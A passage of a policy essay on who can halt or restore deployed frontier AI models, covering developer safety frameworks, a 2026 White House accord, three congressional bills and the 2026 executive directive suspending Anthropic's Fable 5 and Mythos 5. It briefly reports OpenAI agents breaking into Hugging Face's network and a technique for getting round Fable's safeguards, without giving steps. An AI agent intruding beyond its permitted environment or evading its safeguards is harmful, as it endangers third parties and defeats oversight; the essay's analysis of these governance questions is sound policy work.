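| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the corporation's directors | Indirect, through those directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Requires safety measures; stops a release | Probably, if "safety measures" include withdrawal |
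| Google DeepMind's governance body | Approves the safety case before release | The framework provides for updated safeguards and does not mention withdrawal |

### What the frameworks promise after release

Perez found that the developers' frameworks provide for delaying or withholding a model but not for halting one that is already running. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company updates the safety case after release as testers find new weaknesses, and it may strengthen the safeguards, but the framework does not specify who would switch the model off if the safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also concentrates on decisions before deployment, but it lets the board reverse management's decisions, which could include a decision to leave a model running.

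Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the exception in its earlier form. Version 2.2, from May 2025, set conditions for both withdrawing and restoring a deployed model. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not supply at once, and no interim measure reduced the risk enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw it, replace it with a less capable one, and bring it back only when the required safeguards were ready. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the wider commitment that included this rule, which was to hold back a model until the required safeguards were in place, whatever competitors did. Perez's finding therefore fits the later policy better than the earlier one.

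A developer that wants to withdraw a system can do so without a withdrawal clause in its policy, because a company that runs a service can turn it off. Anthropic did not need such a clause to withdraw Fable within hours. The clause matters when people inside the company disagree, because without one the decision falls to whoever already has the most influence. If the policy names the evidence that requires withdrawal, a safety team can point to it and a board can ask why management did not follow it.

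All three developers have also signed the EU's code of practice. It includes a commitment on withdrawal that their own frameworks leave vague or omit, although each company still makes the judgement.

### How internal limits have held up

The hardest test of an internal right came on November 17, 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him. But Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

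A law firm later investigated for OpenAI and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board therefore had the formal authority to remove him, but it lacked support from the people and suppliers the company depended on, and it had given them little explanation. The dispute did not concern a dangerous model, and staff might react differently to clear evidence of one. Still, the outcome is a bad precedent for any body whose main power over a model is to replace the people in charge. The power of OpenAI's safety committee to stop a release may be more robust because using it does not require anyone to lose their job.

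DeepMind's founders sold the company without securing the protections they had hoped for in a form that bound the buyer. After Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, partly so that a profit-seeking parent would not have sole control of powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021 without agreeing to one.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own work with Astra, one of its most capable models. Companies can evidently limit even their internal use of models, which public law barely covers. But OpenAI did this only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when it was under intense scrutiny. It would be stronger evidence if such restrictions lasted through a year with little scrutiny and a competitor ahead. The company that adopted them can also lift them.

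Developers have both tightened and loosened their written safety frameworks. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by extending safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses and adding risks from models that might resist human control. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard in May 2025 to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied the standard to a model. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic then dropped its promise to hold back even if competitors did not, but added regular public risk reports and some outside review.

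Competition explains much of the loosening. Developers make a serious argument that if the most careful company stops while the others continue, it loses its influence over the technology and the world may be no safer. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow development only if the whole industry does. In the same filing, Anthropic presents using AI to speed up AI research as essential to keeping up with rivals.

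This argument about competition applies better to training than to withdrawal. A developer that takes one faulty version offline loses some revenue and annoys its customers, but it can put back the previous version and go on competing. Competition is therefore a poor reason for leaving withdrawal out of a safety framework, even if it is a fair reason for refusing to be the only developer that pauses research.

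### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, builds on companies' internal bodies. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each should establish:

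1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes what they find.

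In Fama and Jensen's terms, the accord mostly strengthens monitoring. It covers models in use as well as in training, an improvement on frameworks that concentrate on release. But it does not give the auditor or the committee a right to suspend a model. To halt one, the committee would have to rely on whatever authority the company's board had already given it. The committee's independence may also need watching at Anthropic, which is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and so is exempt from the usual requirement that most directors be independent.

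The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House published some in December, after a meeting with the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

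The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are to check, and they have no deadline. Each company chooses its own auditor. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so in Bovens's terms the forum that hears the account is part of the organisation giving it. The board could impose consequences on management, but nobody outside the company has a right to ask the board what it did with the report.

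The accord creates no legal duties, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law eventually, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. If Congress passed such a law, the companies would already have auditors and committees that the law could give real powers.

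### Judging one's own case

Critics object that all these arrangements leave the developer with a conflict of interest. The company that must decide whether to withdraw a profitable model would lose the revenue, while much of the harm from keeping it falls on other people. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, argued after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball. In May 2026, *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, as saying that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate".

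Developers can answer that they pay for their mistakes. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. This liability resembles Fama and Jensen's safeguard of making owners bear the results, but it works less well here. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the law on harms from chatbots is unclear, so a developer may never pay for some of the damage. The founders who control Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in it. This weakens their motive to put profit before safety, but it also reduces what they would lose from a bad decision.

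A better reply is that an outside judge may know too little to decide well. Perez reports that Anthropic contested the June 2026 order, arguing that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific finding to the contrary. If Anthropic was right, the order deprived its customers of two models for weeks with little gain in safety. But a company could make the same three points just to protect its sales, and people outside the dispute had no way to tell whether Anthropic was doing that.

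Anthropic responded by accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

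## The case for a public licensing authority

By calling for a statutory process, Anthropic accepts much of the case for a public licensing authority, but supporters of licensing want a public body to have more than a power to block. Acting under a statute, it would decide whether a company may deploy a powerful model and on what conditions the company may keep it running.

Proponents' main argument concerns who bears the risk. A developer's engineers may be the best people to estimate how often a triage model will rank a patient too low, but their knowledge of the model does not settle how many missed heart attacks are acceptable in exchange for shorter queues. Patients bear that risk without having agreed to it, but they do have some indirect say over a statute and the body that applies it.

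The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made this case to the Senate in September in a joint letter with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations. They asked that government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) argued that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

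Supporters also claim that only a statutory regulator combines legal force, published criteria and review of its decisions. The alternatives in use in 2026 fall short of this. The June order against Anthropic had legal force, but the government disclosed no specific finding to justify it. The White House Accord has published terms but no legal force. However, the European Commission already has all three to some degree for general-purpose models without issuing licences. Developers can release a model in Europe without prior approval, and the Commission must justify any restriction.

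A licence requirement makes the developer show that a model is safe enough before it runs, rather than letting it run until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

### Where the idea comes from

Anderljung and colleagues gave the best-known early argument for licensing frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, including after release; developers find it hard to stop a deployed model from causing harm; and capabilities spread quickly once a model is public. They called for standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are doing, and for a way to enforce compliance, such as licensing or giving a supervisor the power to impose penalties. Their proposed standards included monitoring models after deployment and responding to the findings. This follows from the first problem,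 since approval at release can't account for a dangerous capability that appears months later.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Frank Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri (2024) drew on past harms to argue that lawsuits and penalties after the fact had left many injured people with little or no recourse. They concluded that a company should have to show, before deployment, that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate to its purpose and correctable.

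In the hospital case, Pasquale and Malgieri would license the triage agent, so the software firm would have to prove that the agent ranks older patients accurately before any hospital could use it. Anderljung and colleagues would instead regulate the underlying model, mainly for severe risks to public safety, and an evaluation for those risks would be unlikely to detect a fault in how the agent ranks chest pain.

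American politicians have mostly taken up the second idea. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says OpenAI openly advocated licensing around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulating AI and opposed the states' attempts to do so. Some senators have proposed federal oversight in bills that did not become law. The 2024 *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

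### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three more ambitious proposals had been made, but none had become law. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which has since become a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

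*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much they leave the developer to decide.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The government, which must approve the model first | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | The developer, if the model meets federal standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
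| What is reviewed | Advanced models | The developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards | Models, before internal or external deployment |
| Who does the testing or checking | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations with a federal licence | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power over a dangerous model | Government can block it | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order | Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency halting order |

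*The FRONTIER Act column includes details from the version introduced in July.*

Of these bills, only the MONITOR Act amounts to full licensing of models, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act also uses licences, but it gives them to the organisations that check the developers. Trahan's bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so it does not meet the minimum in the coalition's letter.

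*Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on July 23, with four co-sponsors, seven weeks after a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, was published. ARI objected that the July version left companies to weigh the costs and benefits of deploying a high-risk model, and that it would permanently override state AI laws. It did credit the bill with letting the government halt deployment afterwards. The November revision dealt with the objection about state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their own more capable successors. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill.

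Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would intervene most in how companies develop AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or what resources go into development, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy described it as clear rules plus "an outside set of eyes".

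### What the bills would do about a model already in use

The bills are most developed on what happens before release. Requiring approval before release does not by itself settle what happens to models that millions of people already use when a licensing law takes effect. Vietnam's AI law needed transitional rules for such systems. A power to "block" a model, as in the MONITOR Act, is clear enough for a model awaiting approval but less clear for one that hospitals already depend on.

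The emergency powers matter more for a running model. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's version as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which seems to cover models in use. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set out a more detailed procedure. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order but has to justify it at a hearing, and the developer can go to court.

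Three days is a long time if an agent is already inside another company's network, although a verifier could telephone the Secretary within the hour. The greater difficulty is that the verifier must first notice the intrusion. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and an outside organisation reviewing OpenAI's safety framework might well have taken longer.

The hearing also affects who can restore a model. Under the July bill, the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing. If the Secretary fails to meet it, the order is presumably lifted and the model comes back without the new evidence that Han and Boyle would require. That protects a developer against an arbitrary order, which was Anthropic's complaint in June. But it also means the government must prove its case a few days into an incident, when the evidence may be thinnest. A licensing law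 could avoid this by requiring the Secretary to justify the initial halt and, if a hearing upholds it, requiring the developer to justify the model's return. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills identifies nobody with a separate power to decide on restoration.

None of these emergency powers seems designed for an ordinary correction, such as ordering the developer to restore the previous version of its model for medical customers. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting a continuing power to change how a developer works, through its limits on growth and its oversight requirements, but those apply more to how companies build models than to faults in a particular product.

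The bills are also meant for very large harms. *The FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the House in July, defined catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that developers would have to report a wide range of incidents under that bill, while the government could act only on the largest. Six emergency departments could treat some patients dangerously late for months without reaching either threshold. Protecting those patients would still require Pasquale and Malgieri's kind of licence, which covers the use rather than the model.

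Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development. A new regulator does need to be set up before it can write standards or hire evaluators. But for those 18 months, the United States government could stop models with few of the published criteria that are meant to prevent arbitrary or personally motivated orders.

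California may act sooner. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Hashim and colleagues report that Xavier Becerra, who had just won the election to succeed Newsom, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

### Whether a regulator could know enough

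The usual objection to licensing is that a public authority would not understand what it was approving. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal review, observes that the requirement binds developers only in proportion to the agency's capacity. An agency without the staff to examine every frontier release will either delay models for no good reason or approve them without proper review. If it approves them without proper review, the developer keeps the real authority while the public is told that the agency holds it.

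According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Great American AI Act would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. That works out to about $20 million per developer across the five or so leading ones. Anthropic, which went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, can outbid the government for almost any engineer it wants.

The small number of developers also helps the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five companies to examine, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. An agency with a few hundred capable people might be enough, since it would need to be able to judge whether the evidence for a frontier model is sound, but not to build one.

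Licensing also changes who has to produce that evidence. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model has to make the effort to investigate herself, whereas a licence applicant has to inform the authority or go without approval. This gives the developer a reason to disclose its test results but also to leave out the bad ones, so the authority still needs a right to inspect. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave verification organisations access to unredacted records at any time and prohibited material misrepresentations in their reports.

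The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would avoid the limits of government pay scales by relying on private verifiers, who can charge market rates. The July bill would require each very large developer to retain a verifier, but a verifier that depends on a developer for income may be reluctant to report it to the Secretary. The White House Accord has the same weakness, but the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to hold a federal licence, which they could lose, and to report imminent danger to someone outside the company.

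The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would be government employees, so they would avoid the conflict over fees. They would see the logs and talk to the staff, which would bring them as close to the developer's own knowledge as an outsider can get. However, they would be hard to recruit, and after two years in the developer's building they might come to largely share the developer's views.

An authority could also lack independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* found that the July bill gave an Under Secretary of Commerce a long list of duties but created the post in a single line of the definitions. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries require. This may be an accident of drafting, but it would make the regulator's powers less durable, because a new Secretary who disliked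 the regime could appoint someone to neglect it while the law stayed in place. All three bills place the regulator inside a department whose head serves the president, so its independence from the government of the day would depend on details such as how its leader is appointed.

### Whether licences protect the companies that already have them

Licensing brings fixed costs for lawyers and evaluations, as well as months of delay, all of which a large company can absorb more easily than a new one. Many people became suspicious when OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, and some of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that companies might capture the regulator.

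Limiting the scope of regulation answers much of this objection. The FRONTIER Act's verification requirement applies to "very large" frontier developers, so a start-up that builds a triage agent on someone else's model would not need a verifier. Review also costs little compared with training a frontier model, which is already too expensive for almost everyone. The objection applies more strongly to licences for high-risk uses, which Pasquale and Malgieri propose. The software firm in the hospital case may have thirty employees and compete with large medical suppliers that may have departments for regulatory approval.

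By 2026, some critics worried more about incumbents asking for light rules than heavy ones. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it already was to prevent the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that passing it would leave Congress unwilling to pass anything stronger. If he is right, a poor licensing law could give developers more control than they would have without one, since they could cite federal approval when anyone else objected.

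The treatment of state law matters because an industry that captures the only regulator controls oversight in every state. Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do net harm as written because it overrode state AI laws so broadly. The three bills of late 2026 leave stronger state laws in place, which makes such control harder to gain but could create conflicts between a federal approval and a state shutdown order.

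### Whether approval suits software that keeps changing

Many people who favour licensing have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined how well the FDA's method, which they call approval regulation, would transfer to frontier AI. Under approval regulation, a company must carry out a minimum of experiments, and the government's permission depends partly or wholly on the results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple version of this method fits frontier AI badly in several places.

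A drug regulator approves a fixed molecule, but it is hard to define what an AI regulator would approve. In the hospital case it could be the model, the model with the software firm's instructions, or the whole agent with its access to the booking system. Some of the harms are also more uncertain than a pill's side effects, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating their probability. Harms can spread to people who never used the product. And several companies build and run the system, so no single applicant controls everything that needs testing.

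Frequent updates make licensing harder. If every new version needs approval, a security fix has to wait while users keep running the faulty version. If only major versions need it, someone has to decide which changes are major, and the developer will usually know before the authority does. A model can also behave differently once a customer connects it to new tools, even if its weights haven't changed.

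One reply is to stop approving products one at a time. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for doing this. The bill licenses organisations to assess whether a developer has a framework that would reduce catastrophic risk if followed, rather than writing technical standards into law. The framework can stay the same while the models change every week, and the licensed organisations can update their methods without an act of Congress.

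ARI identified the drawback of that flexibility in July. When the public authority approves only the process, the developer still decides about each model. A developer could follow an approved framework faithfully and still reach a conclusion that the public would reject. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes something in between, a continuing permission that would allow small fixes immediately but require review of changes beyond the approved scope. Its success depends on defining that scope in terms someone outside the company can check.

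Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They expect that better testing methods and experience with other forms of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles. That is an argument for starting with reporting and inspection and moving to approval later. The argument is weaker if the most dangerous models are a year or two away, as several of the bills' supporters believe.

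### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most frontier AI rules apply to a model once its training passes a compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying them instead to a company once its AI development reaches a certain scale, measured for example by its annual spending on AI research and development.

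The case for licensing AI developers rather than individual models rests on two main points. First, training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now gain a lot of capability from the computation a model does after training, while working on a problem. Second, much of the risk comes from how a company behaves, including how it secures its weights and what it does with unreleased models, so a rule about the properties of any one model won't address that risk.

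The Hugging Face break-in strongly supports the second reason. A licence for releases would not have covered the internal model that was mainly responsible, but a supervisor of the company could have asked how OpenAI isolated its test environments. The SAFE AI Act would instead close this gap by having government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

Duties that attach to the company also carry over when the developer retires one model and trains the next, so the supervisor does not have to start again. But a large developer could sell a model to a company below the spending threshold, and the duties would not follow the model unless the law provided for that. The threshold would also miss a small group that spends little to make an open-weight model dangerous.

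The two approaches can be combined, as they already are in the FRONTIER Act, which singles out very large developers, has verifiers assess their general conduct, and allows emergency orders for particular models. A legislature could also require the company itself to hold a license before developing any frontier model.

But revoking a company's licence is a clumsy way to stop one faulty system. It would shut down every model the company runs, including those that hospitals, banks and government departments use for unrelated work, and no regulator would do that over a triage agent. A developer that knew this could ignore a good deal of pressure. To have real authority over a deployed system, a regulator that licenses companies would also need the power to restrict or suspend a single model, or a single use of it.

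## The case for the executive and its security agencies

A licensing regulator needs a statute before it can suspend a model, and Congress has not passed one. In June 2026, the executive branch forced two models offline without such a statute. Supporters of executive power argue that some dangers require such action. A new way to attack computer networks can spread within hours, and a regulator that must hear from the company and publish its evidence may act too late.

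Some of that evidence may also be secret. The harm a model can do by finding software flaws depends partly on how many flaws remain unpatched in important systems, and a government won't publish a list of weaknesses in its own military networks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect those networks, can compare a model's abilities with that list. A developer or an ordinary regulator couldn't easily do so.

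President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), builds on this reasoning. It directs the security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order also tells agencies to strengthen their own defences and to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. If a developer delays a release, only the government can order federal agencies to patch their computers in the meantime.

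Even harsh critics of the administration accept part of this case. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the executive may need to act against a model that threatens national security, and that another administration might have treated Anthropic's models similarly.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

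Anthropic decided to release both models on June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic said none of them had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release.

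On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency said it believed someone could strip away the safeguards.

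Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic says officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic left Fable running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable and a second model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had chosen that restriction. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone, and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

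The government also decided when the models could return. On June 26, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new filter blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

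Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return based on evidence. The process resembles Han and Boyle's proposal for restoration, but it lacked independent approval because the Commerce Department imposed the restriction, tested the repair through one of its own offices and then lifted it.

### What the evidence supported

The two sides described the weakness very differently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, claimed that it made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

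Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws. Several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable when Anthropic later tested them. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Commerce Department has no power to switch it off. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable deprived attackers of very little.

The government could still have reasonably feared that a small gap in Fable's safeguards might be the first sign of a larger one. Only those safeguards kept the public from using the dangerous abilities Fable shared with Mythos, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. But no developer can promise perfect safeguards, and Anthropic warned that treating any narrow gap as grounds for withdrawal would halt almost every new frontier model.

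The episode is weak evidence for the argument from secrecy. The warning came from a private company, and Anthropic later reviewed the report that contained it. The NSA may have added something classified, but by the evening of the directive the company had received only verbal evidence from the government.

Officials and people close to them also gave several reasons, each implying a different condition for bringing the models back. Sacks wanted the weakness fixed. Another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China might use the model or copy it. Anthropic met the first condition with its new filter. Because the directive remains unpublished,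 outsiders cannot tell whether the other two conditions applied or were met.

### Export law as an off-switch

The government has not stated the legal basis for the directive. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, concludes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department most likely used the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

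Rozenshtein finds this use of the law plausible but uncertain. The regulations most clearly cover a model's weights, but customers who use Fable over the internet never receive them. A control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. The regulations might also cover dangerous information the model produces, but to ban every foreign user on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters don't work. Export law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to some remote access, which suggests many members doubted the existing law went that far.

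Export law is also a poor basis for a general power to stop AI. The directive restricted foreigners' access, and Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, whatever danger the model posed to them.

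In the hospital case, export law would give the government no obvious way to act on a triage agent that ranks older patients too low, but the government could still disable the agent by accident. If the software firm had built the agent on Fable, six emergency departments would have lost it on a Friday night because of a hacking risk unrelated to triage. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the hospitals would not have validated the agent on any of them.

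### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Two weeks after the directive, the government influenced a release without issuing an order. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that he told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Center for American Progress cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

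OpenAI had agreed to the delay, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models for refusing a request. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the government's programme "voluntary" in name only. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration had also begun to dictate which organisations get early access to new models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

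Executive Order 14409 is consistent with both the denial and the pressure. It does not authorise mandatory licensing, but that limit applies only to its section on frontier models. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could use export law ten days later without breaching the order. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce against the government in court.

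It also does not define a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the classified criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

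Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without a legal requirement. The test is classified, so a developer can only learn whether its model is covered by approaching the government. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. A developer could still stay away and bet that officials would not escalate, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after the events of June.

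### The dispute over licensing without a statute

Transformer agrees with the administration that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but says the government created "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials acted after release, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. The Center for American Progress adds that Congress never explicitly authorised the arrangement. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly described the executive order as, in effect, an involuntary system of prior approval.

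The government may also have lacked the expertise that is supposed to justify executive control. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had made no preparations and hired none of the necessary experts. He called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

Without published criteria, it is hard to tell a security judgement from a grudge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the directive. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Sacks denied that the directive was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later partly support him, since OpenAI had better relations with the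 administration. But OpenAI received a request before it released its model, while Anthropic received an order three days after release.

Officials openly gave distrust as a reason. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A regulator may reasonably be stricter with a company that plays down a fault, but the company then needs to know what conduct will count against it and to have somewhere to dispute the accusation.

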